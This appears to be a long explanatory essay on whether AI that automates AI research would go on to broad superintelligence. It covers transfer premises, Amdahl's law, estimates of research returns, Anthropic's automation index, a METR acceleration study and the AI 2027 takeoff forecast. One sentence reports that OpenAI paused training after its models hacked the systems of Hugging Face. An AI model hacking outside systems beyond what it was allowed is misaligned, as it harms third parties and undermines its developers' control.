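# From automated AI research to broad superhuman capability: the transfer assumptions and how forecasts handle them

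## The argument and the steps it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over designing better AI systems, and AI progress speeds up as a result. In many forecasts, AI soon automates AI research, the research then accelerates, and superintelligence follows within months or a few years. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

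The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

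Good's machine can design machines because, by definition, it already excels at every intellectual activity. The modern argument instead starts with a system that excels at one such activity, AI research, and concludes that the system or its successors will excel at the rest. That conclusion does not follow from Good's definition and needs separate support.

Some of Good's earlier writing is closer to the modern form. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, started with a machine merely "good enough" to design a better one and went straight to a world in which machines handle "all the problems of science and technology". Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected an "explosive development in science" at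 that stage.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the intelligence explosion would keep going, which is a separate question from whether skill at building AI brings other skills with it. In 2010, Chalmers restated Good's argument in *The Singularity* as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the argument rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported well enough.

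Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make the inference in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They write that if automated research sets off an explosion, AI systems "could rapidly eclipse human experts across most domains". They add that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman generally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is firmer in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It expects systems that can automate AI research to have "skills that would transfer to the rest of science", but states this in one sentence, without an argument.

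In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls the step from automated research to general superintelligence a "natural inference" and finds it in the scenario *AI 2027*, among other places. Reed rejects the inference, arguing that skill at most tasks takes practice in the real world.

### Seven premises

Written out in full, the route from automated AI research to a transformed world has seven premises.

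1. **AI systems automate AI research.** They do the coding, the experiment design and the analysis by which companies make better AI.
2. **The loop strengthens itself.** Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI again, and the gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
3. **The gains carry over to other cognitive work.** A system that excels at software and AI research also excels at law, chemistry or running a company, or picks these up quickly.
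4. **That work becomes reliable.** The system succeeds often enough, and notices its own mistakes often enough, for people to depend on it without checking everything.
5. **Someone obtains the knowledge that needs physical experiments.** No amount of existing text settles how a new compound behaves in a human liver.
6. **Robots and factories turn designs into things**, in useful quantities.
7. **Institutions adopt the results.** Firms reorganise, regulators approve, hospitals and armies buy.

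The number of premises a forecast needs depends on what it predicts. A forecast of faster progress in AI itself needs only the first two. Superhuman performance at remote work, meaning anything a person could do from a computer, needs premises 1 to 4. So does superintelligence as defined above, since the definition leaves out physical tasks. A claim that AI will transform medicine or industry needs more, because a new drug, for example, has to go through laboratories, production lines and regulators before any patient takes it. The later premises don't form a strict sequence. A mathematical proof needs no factory, and a better program for searching case law needs lawyers to adopt it but no laboratory.

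People who take the explosion seriously accept much of this. Chan and colleagues grant that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Anthropic likewise writes that recursive self-improvement, its term for AI that designs and develops its own successor, would not by itself imply an immediate change in industrial production or in how societies organise.

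The inference also includes the word "soon", so the forecast could fail even if all seven premises eventually came true, for example if one of them took thirty years.

### Training, time horizons and effective compute

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. Training sets these parameters in stages. In the first, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simulated task with automatic scoring is called a training environment.

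Software suits this method because a test can show within seconds whether code works. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that much recent progress has relied on such verifiable rewards and that performance may plateau where none exist. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work: it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it gives AI companies a competitive edge, and those companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. These are good reasons to accept premise 1, but most of them are also reasons to expect other work to lag behind, which counts against premise 3.

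The most widely used measure of progress is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours. The success rate is easy to overlook. Anthropic's text, for example, refers to tasks that models can "reliably complete" and gives the 50% rate in a footnote, which adds that the trend looks the same at 80%.

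Ord also points out that a model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of computer task in METR's test set with perfect reliability at any length. It might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples, which the test set does not measure.

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In a software intelligence explosion, this kind of progress accelerates through better algorithms and data while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

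Ord observes that much of the recent modelling tracks efficiency because growth in effective compute is easier to model than growth in intelligence. He suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name for what such models describe. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers, but those researchers can't necessarily do anything new. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as research output per unit of compute on the tasks already automated. The paper rejects as implausible any model in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. If adding researchers cannot make up for lower ability even within AI research, the number of automated researchers is weak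 evidence of what they could do in medicine. Ord similarly concludes that effective compute could grow without limit and the resulting system might still not outperform people in every field.

### Ability, learning speed and effect

People arguing about premise 3 often conflate whether a system can do a task, how quickly it learns the task, and what effect its doing the task has on the world.

A model's current ability, its learning speed and its practical effect are separate matters, as the example of preparing Portuguese tax returns shows. A model may do this badly today, and it might need twenty worked examples to become expert, or two million. Even an expert model will change little if the tax office accepts returns only from licensed accountants.

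The distinction between ability and learning speed matters for how intelligence is defined. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires a wide variety of capabilities. By that definition, passing many tests is weak evidence of intelligence if each one required heavy training. A system with few skills would rate higher if it could learn new ones from a handful of examples.

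It also means premise 3 could be true in two ways. An automated AI researcher's skills might carry over directly, so that it can already write good contracts, for example. Or it might lack that skill but learn it quickly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some participants found it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would fall far short without costly work to gather data and adapt the system to each new field.

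Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a limited supply of data, and to the need for serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts cannot find the answer by reasoning alone and have to try something, look at the result and try again. High sample efficiency would help much less with this second problem, since a fast learner still has to wait for each experiment to finish.

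Effect is the easiest of the three to overstate, even inside an AI company. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. If code output overstates progress at a company that builds AI, the gap is likely to be wider in a hospital.

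### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer science explains much of that gap. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Making the automated part infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 10 times. Automating 99% of the work at the same hundredfold speed would raise it to about 50 times. Past a certain point, the size of the slow remainder matters far more than the speed of the automated part. A step that limits the whole project because it does not speed up is called a bottleneck.

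As Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the new constraint. Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, applies with more force outside the laboratory. If a drug needs two years of computer work and eight years of clinical trials (invented round numbers), doing the computer work 100 times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over eight.

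The formula assumes that p stays fixed, and people disagree about whether it will. Toner and colleagues describe one model of AI research in which it does. AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot invent whole research programmes or operate data centres, so the pace stays manageable. In another model, faster progress soon overcomes the remaining bottlenecks and p climbs towards 1. In a third, new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing as AI takes over the old kinds. Research can also drop a slow step instead of speeding it up, as when a laboratory learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Amdahl's law is best read as giving the speed-up for a particular division of labour, and a forecaster still has to say how that division will change.

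### Why the premises should not simply be multiplied

Multiplying a separate probability for each of the seven premises is valid only if the premises are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. At 70% each, the product is about 8%, but the inference may not be as weak as that figure makes it look.

The correct rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, taking the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 given premise 1, times the chance of premise 3 given both, and so on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI methods generalise widely. If they do, each premise independently has a 95% chance of being true; if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each premise then has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all seven hold is about 35%, more than four times the 8% that comes from multiplying 70% by itself seven times. The chance is higher because if the first few premises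 come true, AI methods probably do generalise widely, which makes the remaining premises more likely.

*The multiple stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the error with Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass. After Trump had passed four, Silver's estimate of 50% for each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver may have been right to start with a low number. His more likely mistake was to assume that after passing four stages, Trump would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the last two.

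The correlation can also be negative. If companies automate AI research by training heavily on code and on their own workflows, success at premise 1 might be only weak evidence of broad capability, and could even be evidence against it.

The conclusion could also hold without some of the premises. If skill in AI research does not carry over to other fields, a company could use its automated researchers to build training environments for one field after another. Toner and colleagues mention an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments. Existing factories can make many new products without new robots. Broad ability might even come from ordinary human research, without a self-strengthening loop. A low probability for one of these premises therefore does not make the conclusion equally improbable. These alternatives take time,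 though, because a company that has to train its systems for medicine, then law, then logistics will reach broad ability later than one whose research system already has it.

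## How automated AI research could speed itself up

Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so a loop in which AI improves AI speeds up only if its gains more than offset that growing difficulty. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes the loop for a company with a fixed stock of chips. The loop starts with an AI system that can do all the work of a remote AI researcher. Copies of the system look for better architectures, training methods and data, and their findings let the company do more with the same chips. The company can then run more copies of the same quality, or train a more capable successor with the same amount of computation. Either way, a larger or more capable AI workforce does the next round of research.

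### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If E is cumulative research effort and S is software efficiency, S is proportional to E^r. Doubling S therefore requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

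When people do the research, the company has to keep hiring just to hold its pace. When AI does it, the workforce grows with the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many workers share it. The length of each doubling relative to the last, b, is therefore

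b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when b is below 1, which happens exactly when r is above 1. The one-month first doubling in the table is an illustrative assumption.

| r | b | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

If r stayed above 1 forever, infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time, which would be about nine months at r = 1.2 and three and a half months at r = 2. Modellers avoid this absurd result by assuming that software can improve only up to some limit and that r falls as software approaches it.

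An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress. Forethought estimates that efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so a first doubling in one month would be six times faster. At r = 0.8, each later doubling would take 19% longer than the one before, and the twelfth would be the first to take more than six months. The first eleven would have raised efficiency about two thousandfold.

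### Estimating r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, Forethought relies mainly on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Because that estimate leaves out gains from refining models after the main training run, Forethought uses six months instead. Measuring effort by the number of human researchers, it concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

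Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust this kind of estimate for the limits of fixed computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both computing power and staff as research effort. It assumes that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth 1. The inputs are too uncertain to put much weight on that result. The paper reviews estimates of efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold a year for the main training stage at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in effort, these would give ratios of 0.8 and 2.1. The two estimates differ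 partly because they count different things, but the choice between them determines whether a model predicts an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden combine these factors in a simulation that begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8, and they assume that software efficiency can rise to at most between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times its starting level. Under these assumptions, they give about a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of AI progress at the recent overall pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. They roughly estimate that the median forecast in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of their simulated outcomes.

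They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They assume, among other things, that nobody stops the work to understand a result, check its safety or assess the legal risk.

### Computing power for experiments

The formula for b has no term for the chips that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden add one with a production function, an equation that gives an output from the amounts of its inputs. Leaving out constants, theirs is

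research input = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

Labour here is the thinking that AI systems do, compute is the computing power available for experiments, and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, a hundred times as much labour gives only ten times as much research input.

Two more exponents complete the model. One, λ, allows for researchers who work side by side and duplicate each other's efforts. The other, β, sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In this version r = λα/β, and the length of each doubling relative to the last is

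b = 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα

The simple formula is the case where p = 1. A smaller p leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes any acceleration gentler. At r = 2 and p = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, compared with 71% when p = 1.

The economists' ratio of 1 applies when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grew, and α were 0.5, r would drop to 0.5 before any allowance for smarter researchers. Any forecast of an explosion on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on that allowance.

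The equation also assumes, optimistically, that more thinking can always make up for missing chips, though at a worsening rate. Davidson and Houlden flag this assumption as important. Chips and thinking might instead be like lorries and drivers, where extra drivers are useless once every lorry has one. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure how well one substitutes for the other using changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so this input to research is large.

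Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. It responds similarly to the objection that every new generation of AI takes months to train, arguing that efficiency gains can shorten the training runs. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant in which a company uses some of its software progress to shorten training, and their broad conclusion held.

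A harder version of the objection rests on evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. But they suggest that researchers may have found this kind of improvement because they were building ever larger models. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for improvements that don't depend on more compute.

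The supply of chips won't stay fixed either, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more computing power and data. This wider loop makes acceleration easier to reach, but it can move only as fast as financing and construction allow, so Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration.

### Steps that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law applies inside AI research as well. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training depends on two processes whose compute requirements add up, so overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. If AI then improves the second process a hundredfold without changing the first, A rises to 1.98, and further improvements to the second can't raise it above 2. They call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts improving the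 other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

*AI 2027* responds that better-chosen experiments can get around such bottlenecks. A researcher with good research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, needs fewer experiments to reach the same finding. If AI develops better research taste than people, research will require fewer slow steps, even though each one takes as long as before.

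Limited evidence suggests that models' research taste is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly, the rise between models is more informative than the 64% itself.

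Anthropic also argues that automated research may not need taste. Anthropic reasons that most progress in AI is incremental, so the gains would still compound if Claude did everything except set the direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. Amdahl's law suggests a limit to these gains. If setting the direction took 5% of the original time and never got faster, research could become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but the speedup would level off without growth elsewhere.

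Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study by the company in which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* adds that each engineer now commits about five times as much code as six months earlier, though Anthropic cautions in the study that more code is not necessarily better code. Agents that spend most of a session waiting have a lot of unused capacity, so better delegation could bring large gains from existing models. For the same reason, a faster model would save little time until people hand over more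 decisions.

### Limits on working in parallel

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research input gives ten times the progress, whether the team starts with ten researchers or ten million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

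Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI and one of the nine economists, proposes a second input that he calls parallelisation technology. It covers whatever helps people or machines to divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Progress is then limited by either research inputs or parallelisation technology, whichever is scarcer, and three cases follow.

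- **Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow.** The standard result survives, and r decides whether progress accelerates.
- **It improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances.** An explosion still happens, later and more slowly.
- **It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

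Two things limit how much adding chips and researchers can speed up AI research. Some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can't shorten that wait. Members of large teams also have to plan work that doesn't overlap and learn from each other's results.

Trammell concedes that the second problem should be easier for machines than for people. A new copy starts out knowing everything the other copies know, needs no training period, and can read their code and logs. He expects a large but finite one-time gain from this. He also describes two ways around the limit that don't depend on adding copies. Each copy might become smarter, and developers might learn to make copies that think differently from one another. At present the copies share the same biases, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more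 slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues go furthest in testing the argument against current data. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee such acceleration, because diminishing returns could still prevent it.

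In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They describe the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

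The return to research is the ratio of growth rates discussed above, which they set at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last term. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

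Recent productivity gains have fallen short of this rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

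The true figure is probably below 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high and because people's work is only one part of research. METR (2026) criticized a similar survey, on model use, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and question framing, among other problems. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

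However, 9% is an average over a period when the models changed a great deal. The latest points may well be worth more than the first ones, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is not happening now but could begin soon. In a shorter note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

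### How much of the work AI does now

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

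Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own models did the grading. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes.

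OpenAI reports a similar shift. Cunningham and colleagues quote it as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in early September OpenAI published an update on its attempt to automate research. OpenAI said in the update that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out such interruptions.

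The best evidence on the pace of progress is a METR study that drew on access to Anthropic's unpublished data and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic had reported in September finding no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with a central estimate just under two.

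In informal polls that October, some Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is about what you would expect from Amdahl's law, though enthusiastic self-reporting could also explain much of it.

METR's figure has its own weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, so a doubling of pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Still, the study is good evidence that AI, acting mostly as an assistant, already speeds up AI research at one leading company.

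### Efficiency does not show where AI improves

These models track either software efficiency or a single capability score. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they model effective training compute and no specific capabilities, but they still expect the explosion to produce AI well beyond people in many broad domains. They expect this because their simulation starts with AI that matches human experts throughout AI research, and because they think each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. Those doublings came with training on text about nearly everything, and research aimed at building better AI researchers might improve a different mix of capabilities.

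Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. The condition for the loop to accelerate involves only narrow capability. The condition for broad capability to accelerate adds a term for how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the loop has a total strength of 1.2, so that algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, but the extra term is −0.3 because data on other kinds of work is running short. The sum is 0.9, so broad capability does not accelerate.

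They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, with faster progress in software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, and slow progress in messier fields. Anthropic's most striking results fit that description. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the speedup its models achieved on a small training program rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, on a test with a fixed goal and automatic checks. In another experiment, agents worked out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one and closed 97% of a performance gap, where two researchers had closed 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

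The split between narrow and broad is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a system that only pursues better benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very little data, which could then help in every field. Until such a method appears, faster progress on an index is weak evidence about fields the index doesn't cover. METR's 1.9 comes from an index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might overstate the models' real improvement.

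## The view that research ability carries over to all cognitive work

A forecast of superintelligence has to include the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at law, medicine and all other cognitive work. The best-known attempt to quantify that step is *Takeoff Forecast* by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, work at AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. They think the step is fairly short, as do several other writers.

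### Why research skill might be general skill

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose a direction, split a vague goal into parts, notice that an approach is failing and try another. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland calls these skills long-horizon agency. He recalls that in 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at work that didn't need them, and that the main thing missing was therefore training on long tasks. The same skills help with a lawsuit or a marketing campaign, so a system that learned them from AI research would also have gained what it lacked in many other jobs.

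One objection is that AI learns to code well because tests can check code, and most jobs have no similar check. In the LessWrong discussion below *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecast's authors argued that this advantage of code shrinks as tasks get longer. A program can easily score a task that takes a person two hours, but a project that takes months has few intermediate results that a program can check, and its goal is often vague. Training AI for such projects requires a way to train on work that is hard to score, and law and management present the same obstacle. He therefore doesn't expect AI to automate long coding projects much earlier than it automates fuzzier work.

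By this argument, today's lead in coding could be temporary. The argument would fail if companies found a method that works only for code, such as splitting a month-long project into thousands of pieces that each have their own test.

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger claim. He thinks that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably have to match people on most basic cognitive tasks, including learning from reasonably few examples. Such a system could then learn almost anything else quickly. He expects it to arrive at about the same time as AI that can do any remote job that doesn't require eyesight. He excludes niche expertise that nobody can learn without a lot of interaction with people or the environment, and he doesn't estimate how many jobs depend on it.

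Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, also held that AI research needs many abilities, but they argued that AI may therefore automate it late, perhaps after most other labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it needs many abilities but expect early automation, because AI companies have strong incentives to automate it and easy access to data, and because the work is mostly cognitive. These reasons are similar to those that Chan and colleagues give, and they also suggest that other work will be automated later.

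### How automated researchers could fill the gaps

Transfer doesn't have to be automatic. Automated researchers might start with large gaps in their abilities and then close them.

Automated researchers could build training environments for other fields. For AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine exercises such as replicating a paper, improving on the best published result, or predicting an experiment's outcome before it runs. Automated researchers could write similar exercises for accounting or logistics. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the right answers can be very hard to obtain, which could be a serious obstacle even within AI research. It is probably a bigger obstacle in other fields. In medicine, for example, training in a simulated clinic would work only if the simulated patients responded to treatment as real patients do.

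Automated researchers could also invent methods that learn from less data. A person can become a competent tax adviser after a few years of study and practice, having read far less text than a language model is trained on. If AI systems could learn at least that efficiently, a shortage of examples in a field would matter much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland count poor data efficiency among the problems that might separate an excellent AI coder from an excellent AI researcher. They guess that human scientists would need 2 to 15 years to solve a problem of this kind, and cite the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later system designed to learn from little data.

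A company can also use one AI agent's experience to update every copy, whereas a lawyer's colleagues learn little from a case she loses. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo suggests that learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for poor data efficiency. A million agents that each work for a day accumulate about 2,700 years of experience between them. But they can gain this experience only where customers let them work, and adding more agents doesn't shorten the wait for a result that takes a year to arrive.

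Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, relies heavily on this kind of gap-filling. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he allows that the first systems to automate AI research might be unable to automate some other work. He expects automated AI research to close those gaps quickly, after which AI could do any cognitive job. He adds that a company would have to train and onboard only one automated researcher, which it could then copy.

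These writers differ about what an automated AI researcher must be able to do when it first arrives. Greenblatt thinks it will probably already learn about as efficiently as a person, and so be capable of a broad range of other work. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) the two most plausible limits of current methods, but he suspects that AI could automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either. He expects the resulting speedup in research to produce the missing breakthroughs soon afterwards.

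If Kokotajlo is right about that order, success at AI research is weaker evidence of general ability than Greenblatt supposes. The system might not be able to learn tax law from a modest number of cases until it had invented a better way to learn. General ability would then require a discovery nobody has made yet, and the forecast would depend on how hard that discovery is.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

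Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that matches the best coder in AI research but works 30 times as fast and in many copies. They assume it arrives in March 2027, the date in the scenario, and forecast how long it would take to reach three further milestones.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that researcher is above the company's median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is twice as far above the best professional at every cognitive task as that person is above the median of the whole profession.

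For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or more chips. They then shorten that human-only time by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. The multiplier rises during each step as the AI gets better. The table gives their medians.

| Step | Human-only time | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
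|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

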